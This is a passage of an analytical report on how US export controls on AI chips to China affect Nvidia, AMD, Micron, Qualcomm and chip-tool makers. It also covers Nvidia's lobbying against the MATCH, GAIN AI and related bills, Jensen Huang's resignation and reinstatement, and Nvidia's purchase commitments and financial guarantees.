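AMD competes with Nvidia in AI accelerators. In its annual report, AMD credited its newest accelerators for record sales in 2025 and highlighted an agreement to supply OpenAI with several generations of chips. Export denial affected only part of its Chinese business, mainly an accelerator called the MI308. AMD took a net charge of about $440 million on those chips in 2025, after reversing about $360 million in the fourth quarter, when it sold $390 million of them to China. It recovered about 45% of the original charge,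 while Nvidia recovered about 4% of its charge on the H20 by selling chips outside China. AMD's total sales to China still rose by 24% in 2025, because it mostly sells other products there.

Intel mainly makes general-purpose processors, which AI servers need alongside their accelerators. Intel reported that AI was strengthening demand for these processors, but its revenue fell by 4% in the last quarter of 2025 amid industry-wide supply shortages, and it made a net loss of $267 million for the year. A supplier with unfilled orders should lose little from a blocked sale, as Nvidia's case shows, but unlike Nvidia, Intel was not growing during its shortage.

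The AI buildout benefits Micron by raising memory prices. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory stacked beside the processor. As manufacturers shift more capacity to it, ordinary memory becomes scarce too. Ansari and Garg (2026), in *Micron postQ*, attribute Micron's record results largely to higher prices and the rapid adoption of high-bandwidth memory. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter to May 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Micron takes in as much in about eight days as customers in mainland China and Hong Kong spent in its 2025 financial year. Beijing has also done much to shrink Micron's Chinese business. It banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, according to *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

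The same memory shortage hurts Qualcomm. In February 2026 the company told investors that memory makers were moving capacity to AI data centres, and that several phone makers, especially in China, were running down their stocks of processors (*Q1FY26 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In the September quarter, global smartphone shipments fell by 20% and Qualcomm's phone-chip revenue fell by 26% (CNA, *Qualcomm's smartphone chip sales miss estimates, shares fall*). Part of the revenue drop came from Apple replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. Qualcomm's full-year revenue fell by 3% to $43.1 billion (Telecompaper, *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*).

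Qualcomm is now trying to sell to data centres. Amazon agreed in September to buy up to $60 billion of its AI chips and related products, and Qualcomm aims for $15 billion a year in data-centre revenue by its 2029 financial year. Even if it meets that target, the revenue would be only about three-quarters of what Chinese customers spent on its products in 2025.

Toolmakers gain when chip companies respond to the shortage by building factories. Applied Materials is tracking more than 20 new factories and line expansions for 2027, according to the German article *Applied Materials-Aktie*. Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* reports record sales in South Korea and Taiwan and says major customers now give Applied forecasts eight quarters ahead. Spending on tools comes later than spending on accelerators because chipmakers must decide to expand before they order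 tools, but the forecasts make next year's sales more predictable.

Applied's sales in China have grown too, by about 35% in a year, to $2.64 billion in the latest quarter. China's share of its total sales fell from 29% to 25% only because sales elsewhere grew by about 60%. Denying China finished chips may even help toolmakers, because it gives Chinese companies a reason to build more of their own factories. A toolmaker can therefore do well under the controls on AI chips and still have a lot to lose from controls on its own products.

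### What the MATCH Act would cost toolmakers

Nvidia's forecasts already assume no data-centre computing sales in China, so new US rules on direct sales there can cost it little more. Toolmakers still earn billions of dollars a year in China, and they also earn money from spare parts and maintenance for machines they have already sold. Services brought in 18% of Applied's worldwide revenue in the latest quarter. A ban that covers servicing would cut income from machines already sold in China as well as from new sales.

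The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would do this to foreign toolmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would:

- ban exports to anywhere in China of the lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, a generation older than ASML's most advanced ones
- restrict five Chinese chip companies by name
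- give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' products

An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve features into very cold wafers.

The five companies include SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. According to the article, American toolmakers already may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron still may. The bill would close that gap and write the existing controls on tools into law, so that no administration could loosen them just by changing a rule, as one did for the H200.

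Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A companion bill is before the Senate. 快科技 reported that in late November Congress was still negotiating the text and supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill.

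ASML has the most to lose, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act because it wants to decide its own export controls. ASML argues that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese tools. The company has an obvious interest in making that argument, but research on earlier controls gives the argument some support.

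The bill's effect on American toolmakers is less clear. Its Senate sponsors say in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that it would help these companies, because US restrictions are already stricter than those of allies. Applied and Lam would no longer lose orders to foreign rivals that face looser rules. But every chip factory needs lithography, so a Chinese company that cannot buy more DUV machines would probably order fewer of the other tools too.

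### What earlier controls did to suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the most detailed evidence on suppliers' losses. It studies American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to its blacklists. The main one is the Entity List, which names organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. The paper matches the lists to a database of suppliers and customers, then compares the affected companies with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. The comparison runs from three years before each listing to three years after it.

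Besides cutting ties with blacklisted customers, the affected companies ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese companies than the comparison group did, probably because they feared further controls or illegal resale. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group, but their investment did not fall significantly. Banks reduced the companies' term loans, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods.

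Share prices fell as soon as BIS announced a listing. Over the next 20 trading days, affected suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than a standard model of returns predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. These figures reflect investors' estimates of future profits, not losses the companies recorded. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual fund managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

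One choice in the study's design may exaggerate the effects on revenue and jobs. When BIS had listed the same Chinese customer several times, the researchers kept a supplier in the main analysis only if the first listing was also the one that hurt its share price most. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers. They report similar but less precise results with all 156 included.

The finding that suppliers did not replace their Chinese customers seems to contradict Nvidia's experience. The likely explanation is that the study's company accounts end in 2022, before the AI boom, and its sample covers many industries that have no shortage. A company with spare capacity does not gain new customers simply because it has lost old ones. The study is therefore a better guide to what denial costs suppliers in ordinary times, or those that have not benefited from the boom, than to what it costs Nvidia or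 Micron today.

It also found that blacklisted Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. Its example is ASML, which sold machines to Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales. These findings support the MATCH Act's sponsors, who want allies to follow the same rules, and ASML's warning about Chinese competitors.

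### Forecasts of the damage

Industry forecasts were much gloomier than what followed. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020) modelled two scenarios. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned the study from Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. For each of 32 product lines, the model estimated how much Chinese customers bought from American companies and how much they could buy from others. The table compares the study's forecasts for three to five years ahead with ITIF's figures for 2024.

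| | Revenue of US chip companies | Share of world market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, actual | $226bn | 48% |
| Forecast if the Entity List restrictions of 2020 stayed | $190bn | 40% |
| Forecast if the US banned all chip sales to China | $143bn | 30% |
| 2024, actual | $318bn | 50% |

The United States kept its 2020 restrictions and added more, yet its chip companies earned $128 billion more in 2024 than in the milder forecast.

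ITIF made its estimate in November 2025, when the boom was well under way. It assumed that a complete break would remove all $77 billion of American chip companies' 2024 sales to China in the first year. It then divided those sales among other countries' companies according to their existing market shares, and South Korean companies gained the most, $21 billion. Because American companies spend about 18% of revenue on research, ITIF concluded that they would cut research by about $14 billion. It also modelled partial breaks that would remove 10%, 25% or 50% of sales to China.

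ITIF's estimate is an upper limit on the first-year loss because its model assumes that no other customers buy the chips China would have bought. Nvidia relies on those replacement sales. ITIF also describes a full break as hypothetical and notes that actual controls are much narrower. Its market forecast is already out of date. Without a break, ITIF expected all American chip companies together to earn about $396 billion a year after five years. Nvidia alone expects about $424 billion in FY27, though that total includes networking equipment and whole systems.

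The controls may have cost companies revenue even where forecasts of the losses proved wrong, because actual revenue also reflects everything else that happened. The AI boom added far more revenue than the forecasts expected the controls to remove, but it made up for blocked sales only at companies that were short of capacity.

The forecasts also described a China that stopped buying American chips, which had not happened by 2024, when American companies still supplied half of Chinese demand. A larger loss may still come if Chinese buyers switch to local suppliers. Qualcomm's revenue fell in 2026 because of expensive memory and the loss of Apple's business, not US controls on AI chips, which do not cover its phone processors.

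### Which companies pass the financial test

A harsh version of the financial test is whether one year's sales growth outside China would have made up for losing all sales in China. Current controls are far narrower than that for all these companies, but the test shows which of them could absorb tighter rules.

| Company | Revenue from China | One-year rise in revenue elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
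| Micron, year to August 2025 | $2.6bn | $12.7bn |
| Applied Materials, quarter to October 2026 | $2.6bn | $2.9bn |
| AMD, 2025 | $7.8bn | $7.3bn |
| Qualcomm, year to September 2025 | $20.3bn | $2.8bn |

Micron passes easily, and its growth since then has made China even less important to it. Applied passes by a small margin. Its sales outside China in the latest quarter were 14% higher than its total sales in the same quarter a year earlier. AMD falls just short on 2025 figures, but it can comfortably bear the existing controls because they affect only a small part of its Chinese sales.

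Losing the Chinese market would be far from commercially sustainable for Qualcomm or Intel. Intel's total sales shrank slightly in 2025, and China provided about $12.7 billion of them. Neither company has faced that loss, because Washington still allows most of what they sell in China.

Whether Lam, KLA and ASML could make up for losing China depends on how long the factory boom lasts. A company that earns a third of its revenue in China must increase its other sales by 50% to replace that revenue, and one that earns a fifth there needs a 25% increase. Total sales at Lam and KLA each grew by about 24% in the year to June 2025, which would not have been enough. Applied's sales outside China have since grown by about 60% in a year. If Lam and KLA have matched that pace, they too could now replace their Chinese sales, but a slowdown in factory building would leave them short again.

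## Why Nvidia lobbied for China sales during the boom

Qualcomm earns almost half its revenue in China, so it has an obvious reason to fight tighter controls. Nvidia's reasons are harder to see. It had more orders than chips, so a blocked Chinese sale cost it little. Lost revenue alone therefore doesn't explain why its disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, as the shortage grew. The spending figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a Washington group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

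### The H20 campaign, April to August 2025

When the US government began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China in April 2025, Jensen Huang lobbied against the requirement himself. Two former employees said he had once considered government affairs trivial, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. He met Trump at Mar-a-Lago, testified before Congress and found an ally in David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to Mukherjee's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (2025). In July he made his case in the Oval Office, and within days Nvidia announced that the administration was changing its policy.

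The timing suggests the campaign mattered, but officials gave other reasons. They tied the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government could allow the sales because the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product.

This first campaign is more consistent than it seems with the theory that a shortage reduces lobbying, because Nvidia was not short of H20s. It had unsold stock that few customers outside China wanted, and reopening China would have let it clear that stock. Sims reported that making more H20s could take nine months, because TSMC's factories were full and Nvidia had moved the capacity to other products. Any new H20s would therefore have competed with better chips for factory space.

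In August, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in return for licences. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company had licences and was prepared to pay, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s under licence, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million, a trivial sum for the company.

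### The H200 campaign and its conditions

The H200 is a better test, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and did not need a special market for it. Huang lobbied to sell it to China when chips were scarce. On 3 December 2025, two weeks after telling investors that cloud GPUs were "sold out", he met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that Nvidia could not keep offering China degraded chips because Chinese customers would not accept them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Trump announced the H200 decision five days after the meetings.

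Huang may have wanted approval for more than the H200. Trump had earlier suggested he was open to exports of a downgraded Blackwell, but key members of his cabinet opposed them, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The H200 looks like a compromise because it was older than Blackwell but better than any Chinese chip.

BIS set the terms on 13 January 2026. They include the certificate about American orders, the laboratory test and the cap on volume. Exporters must also certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American users and that the buyer has adequate security, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). They must identify any remote users in listed countries of concern. The rule covers AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. The 25% tariff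 followed a day later.

The cap limits what Nvidia can gain from the decision. Once an exporter has shipped China half as many H200s as it ships to American users, it can send more only if Americans keep buying a chip that is now two generations old.

### Lobbying spending and revenue

US law requires companies to report their lobbying costs every quarter. Nvidia spent $90,000 on lobbying in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). The table's figure for the first quarter of 2024 comes from Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, and the figure for the rest of that year comes from Issue One's annual total. The 2025 figures come from the data company Quiver Quantitative and from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures come from a filing by Nvidia (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000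 per Day* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters, so the periods match only roughly.

| Lobbying period | Disclosed lobbying | Revenue in the matching financial period | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2024 | $0.16m | $26.0bn | $6 |
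| April–December 2024 | $0.48m | $104.5bn | $5 |
| January–March 2025 | $0.94m | $44.1bn | $21 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.62m | $46.7bn | $13 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.90m | $57.0bn | $33 |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46m | $68.1bn | $21 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29m | $81.6bn | $16 |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25m | $96.2bn | $13 |
| July–September 2026 | $2.15m | $115.8bn | $19 |

Between the first and last rows, lobbying spending rose about thirteenfold and revenue a little over fourfold. Most of the increase in lobbying came in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Nvidia spent 36% more on lobbying than in the same months of 2025, while its revenue doubled. Its lobbying spending is also very small for a company of its size. Nvidia took in $2.15 million of revenue about every two and a half minutes in the October quarter, and Meta spent more than five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying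 in 2025.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts Nvidia's lobbying spending higher, at $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. The group may also have included spending reported by outside lobbying firms. Spending rose during the boom by either count.

The first big increase in Nvidia's lobbying spending had little to do with China. In its report for January to March 2025, Nvidia named the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to most countries. The H20 restriction came only after that quarter. Nvidia was defending its access to the markets that were replacing China. Spending then fell in the quarter when Huang was fighting hardest over the H20, so the reports omit much of the lobbying a chief executive does in person.

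Nvidia's later lobbying spending followed Congress's calendar more closely than it followed sales. In both 2025 and 2026 it peaked between July and September, while lawmakers were working on the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The bill passes every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. According to Quiver Quantitative, Nvidia's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 named that bill and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track advanced chips. Two years is a small sample, but it suggests that Nvidia spent most when it had a new restriction to stop.

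In early 2026 Nvidia also reported lobbying on the Remote Access Security Act, a House-passed bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for renting advanced chips over a network. Lobbying reports list bills but not the company's position on them, so this does not prove that Nvidia opposed the bill. Nvidia's commercial interest is clear enough, since Chinese companies renting chips abroad supported billions of dollars of its sales.

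The reports also leave out donations. Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, more than twice the roughly $11 million it has disclosed spending on lobbying since December 2022. Huang later told members of Congress that the White House had asked for the money and that he considered it an "honor" to contribute, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

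### What Nvidia stood to gain

Huang's public argument is about the years after the shortage. Most AI developers write programs with Nvidia's software tools, of which CUDA is the best known. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting those programs, so developers who start on Nvidia chips tend to buy more of them. Chinese developers who cannot get the chips have to learn Huawei's tools instead. They also publish many of the open models that people elsewhere download, and those models could come to run best on Chinese hardware. Nvidia cares enough about this to advertise how such models run on its chips, and in December 2025 it boasted that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, ran ten times faster on Blackwell servers.

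Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad, such as a programmer in Beijing using a data centre in Malaysia, still work with Nvidia's software. This gives the company a reason to care about remote access beyond the sale of the chips.

Huang also argues that denial helps Nvidia's competitors. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he told investors in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A chipmaker with its home market to itself can spread its design costs over many more chips and then compete in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where Nvidia is now growing. Investors seemed to expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit in this way. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose about 500% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in December 2025.

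Critics answer that Beijing will build its own chip industry whatever chips Washington allows it to buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that selling chips to China would itself help the country's domestic industry. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest it does not want to depend on Nvidia.

The dispute with Huang depends partly on whether Chinese chipmakers have spare capacity. If they do, Nvidia's absence gives them orders they would otherwise lose. If they already sell every chip they can make, its absence helps them little, and restrictions on factory equipment slow them far more than competition from Nvidia would. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead. Huang's argument therefore gets stronger as Chinese factories expand, which the equipment controls are meant to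 slow.

Nvidia may have lobbied as insurance against weaker demand. This motive is an inference, but the sums make it plausible. At the 50% margin assumed earlier for sales subject to the tariff, a $50 billion Chinese market would bring in $25 billion of gross profit a year. Nvidia's disclosed lobbying in 2025 cost about $5 million, or 0.02% of that. If the chips did not displace other sales, the lobbying was worthwhile even if it raised the chance of one year's access by only 0.02 percentage points.

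Restrictions written into law could also outlast the shortage. In December 2025, six senators introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act, which would block licences for at least 30 months, or until about June 2028, for chips stronger than those already allowed. Nvidia expects limited supply to hold back its sales until at least January 2028. A company that waited for spare chips before lobbying might find that Congress had already closed the market.

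Other critics object on grounds besides market share. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang could sell whatever he liked if the chips were only for video games, but that they would shape "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Huang has said that China's military would not need American technology. Senator John Kennedy, another Republican, told reporters that he did not consider Huang an objective source on the subject. Huang's financial interest does not make his reasoning wrong, but it means his forecasts of Chinese progress need independent support.

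### American buyers and the GAIN AI Act

A shortage gives American buyers a reason to support export denial. Suppose again that Nvidia can make 100 chips, that customers outside China order 120 and that Chinese customers order 15. If Nvidia fills the same share of every order, customers outside China receive 100 chips when sales to China are banned and about 89 when they are allowed. The ban therefore gives an American cloud company about an eighth more chips, without the company paying for any extra capacity.

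The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did AI safety advocates and members of Congress who favour a hard line on China. Anthropic reported lobbying on it but did not state its position in the report. Because Anthropic buys large amounts of computing, the commercial argument and Amodei's security argument support the same policy.

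Nvidia led the opposition, arguing that the bill would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never leave American customers short to supply China. The White House also lobbied against the measure. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), but congressional negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

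On the day he met the senators in December 2025, Huang said he agreed that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which was close to what the bill required and made his position awkward. Unlike a promise, a law would have limited Nvidia's freedom to decide how to allocate its chips. Exactly a year later, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to kill the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That is about as much as Nvidia disclosed spending on all its lobbying in 2025, including on energy, competition policy and other bills. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details.

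The GAIN AI Act has not become law, but two later measures include parts of it. The certificates under the January 2026 rule protect American supply but give American buyers no right to claim a chip. Banks now backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, a stricter bill that Mast introduced in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite Sacks' opposition. The version that negotiators cleared for the defence bill in December 2026 would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

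American buyers gain more from a ban than from priority over Chinese competitors, because a ban stops those competitors from buying the chips at all. But the same bill would limit remote access, so American cloud companies could lose any Chinese customers they have abroad. They also have much less to gain from denying China chips once chips are plentiful.

### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's influence in Washington depended heavily on Huang, who sat on a White House advisory council on AI and went to Beijing for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May 2026. Nvidia built a larger operation around him that summer. It formed a political action committee, which collects donations from employees and gives them to candidates, and hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations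 Loom*.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs with an Nvidia employee and with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore operator suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to bring him back. Trump campaigned publicly for his return and later disclosed that he had also done so privately, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he had resigned. Trump told CNBC that the board had wanted to know whether there was a national security problem and that the government had said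 there was not, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board.

On 1 December leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. Mast accused him of "willful blindness" and said he most often answered that he did not recall or did not know. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, without saying they were Nvidia's. In May 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

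Huang continued to argue for selling to China, writing in his prepared remarks that a ban on all chip sales would push the country to expand its own industry. He accepted that sales should have national security limits. Nvidia had already stopped its licensed shipments to China, so it had nothing to gain from the argument that quarter.

### Nvidia's influence in December 2026

The White House remains Nvidia's best ally, but its support has limits. Huang was out of office when BIS released the rule on remote access, and it stayed in place after he returned. The day after the board reinstated him, the government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell or Rubin chips.

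Nvidia has lost more ground in Congress. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the defence package: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and he gave it shortly before opening a public hearing with Huang. A year earlier, negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act in the same kind of talks. At the hearing, Warren said, "Mr. Huang lobbied hard to kill those provisions and he won", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

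The scandal explains only part of the change. Supporters had already put versions of all three bills into the Senate's defence bill by October, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. But the House's version had nothing comparable, so negotiators could still have dropped them, as they did the GAIN AI Act. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Trump helped Huang get his job back, which may have strengthened the case for the laws that Nvidia had spent two years trying to stop.

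ASML and its rivals have done better from the negotiations than Nvidia. They won a change to the MATCH Act that lets them keep servicing restricted machines in China if the US government permits it. The earlier text would have banned the work. Nvidia gave way on chip tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly unworkable. On 30 November it said it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use Nvidia's software, which can show auditors where the processors are.

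The defence bill still has to pass both houses and go to the president. Meeks plans more public hearings on Nvidia after Democrats take control of Congress in January. Trump could object to the parts that limit his power over licences, but he already agrees with the main restriction on Blackwell chips, so Nvidia has little reason to expect a veto over it.

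## What a fall in AI investment would do to chip suppliers

Nvidia's setback in Congress in December 2026 did it little financial harm, because other customers were still waiting for the chips it could not sell to China. A fall in AI investment would leave fewer customers waiting. It would also expose Nvidia to costs that do not fall with its sales, because the company has contracted to buy parts years ahead and has promised to cover some of its customers' costs if they cannot.

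### From cancelled orders to unsold chips

A downturn would probably begin with financing. Cloud companies might cut their budgets after poor results, investors might put less money into AI labs, or lenders might refuse loans to neoclouds. These customers would then postpone or cancel chip orders.

Nvidia's revenue would not necessarily fall when customers first cut their orders. The company expects to supply about $742 billion of products in FY28, while its customers' forecasts total as much as $848 billion. Each chip one customer gave up would go to the next in the queue, so Nvidia's sales would look normal until the queue ran out.

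After that, Nvidia would lose a sale with every further cancellation, while parts kept arriving under its purchase commitments. It would have to take charges for stock and parts it could not use, as it did with the H20 in spring 2025. That $4.5 billion charge was almost as large as Nvidia's Hopper sales to China that quarter, and involved only one product and one country.

### Purchase commitments

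Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, nearly eight times the level a year earlier, while quarterly revenue had doubled. The July schedule below comes from Nvidia and the October schedule from Tom's Hardware.

| Payments due in | Schedule in July 2026 | Schedule in October 2026 |
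| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of FY27 | $92bn | $69bn |
| FY28 | $87bn | $203bn |
| FY29 | $88bn | $92bn |
| FY30 and later | $12bn | $26bn |
| Total | $279bn | $390bn |

The $203 billion for FY28 is close to everything Nvidia would need to spend to meet its forecast. At its expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, $742 billion of products would cost $200 billion to $208 billion to make. The match is not exact, because some of the parts will go into products sold a year later and some of Nvidia's costs are not for parts. Still, Nvidia has little room to buy less if sales fall short of the forecast.

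Nvidia has much more room to adjust in FY29. Parts worth $92 billion would support about $335 billion of sales, less than half the sales it plans for FY28. A drop in spending in 2027 would therefore hurt Nvidia more than a drop in 2028, unless it signs many more contracts first. It added $160 billion in contracts in the July quarter and $111 billion in the October quarter.

Prices are a further risk because most of the recent increase is for memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia could pay SK Hynix $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for the newest high-bandwidth memory in 2027, while other large customers would pay $3.70 to $4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. If those prices are fixed, Nvidia would pay more than its competitors only if the market price fell by more than about a fifth.

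At the UBS conference on 1 December, Colette Kress said the risk on the $390 billion was limited because demand was strong and Nvidia would keep needing the parts. But Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Jensen Huang told senior executives in August that he was worried about the volume of wafers and memory Nvidia had agreed to buy, as large cloud companies turned to other chips.

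Nvidia could manage losing customers to competitors more easily than a general downturn. If Google built more of its own chips and bought fewer from Nvidia, it would need memory and packaging for them, so suppliers might let Nvidia out of some contracts. Suppliers would have less reason to do that if the whole industry cut back, because nobody else would want the parts.

### Guarantees and customer financing

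Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially. Those arrangements would cost it money at different times and for different reasons.

| Exposure | Size | What would cause a loss | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid customer bills | $81bn in October 2026 | Customers pay late or not at all | Already possible |
| Shares in AI labs | nearly $50bn invested by August 2026 | The labs' value falls | Any quarter |
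| Agreements with neoclouds | $32bn in October 2026 | Neoclouds cannot rent out their capacity | Mostly from FY28 |
| Guarantees for partners | up to $118bn in October 2026 | A partner or tenant defaults | Mostly from FY29 |

The neocloud agreements would cost Nvidia most when demand was weakest. According to Hudson Labs' summary of Nvidia's filing, Nvidia must buy any committed capacity that its cloud partners don't sell. In July the scheduled amounts were $6 billion for FY28 and $8 billion for FY29. When demand is strong, Nvidia earns a share of the rent above the guaranteed minimum.

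By far the largest guarantee, capped at $105 billion, supports a campus that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI in Ohio. It covers the land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, and OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of its equipment there.

Nvidia is unlikely to pay anything on that guarantee soon. Kress said in November that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) traces the remaining steps through the filings. The guarantee covers nine buildings separately, and each part takes effect when its building is ready for use, which Nvidia first expects in FY29. Before Nvidia paid, OpenAI would have to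 default, the landlord would have to give notice and allow time to fix it, and Nvidia would check the claim. Nvidia's exposure also shrinks as OpenAI pays rent.

Nvidia's other guarantees are much smaller but have grown quickly, from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October.

Adding all these sums together can mislead. Tom's Hardware reported $530 billion of commitments after the July quarter and $540 billion after the October quarter, but the July total included Nvidia's own data-centre leases, cloud contracts and planned share purchases, which the October total left out. Without them, the July total would have been about $424 billion, so commitments rose by around $117 billion. Most of either total is also payment for parts that Nvidia expects to sell at a profit.

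Nvidia's shares in other companies are the exposure most likely to affect its reported profits early. They were worth about $94 billion in July, according to its balance sheet, and gains on them made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of FY27. If AI companies lost value, those gains would become losses, even if Nvidia sold as many chips as before.

### The charge of circular financing

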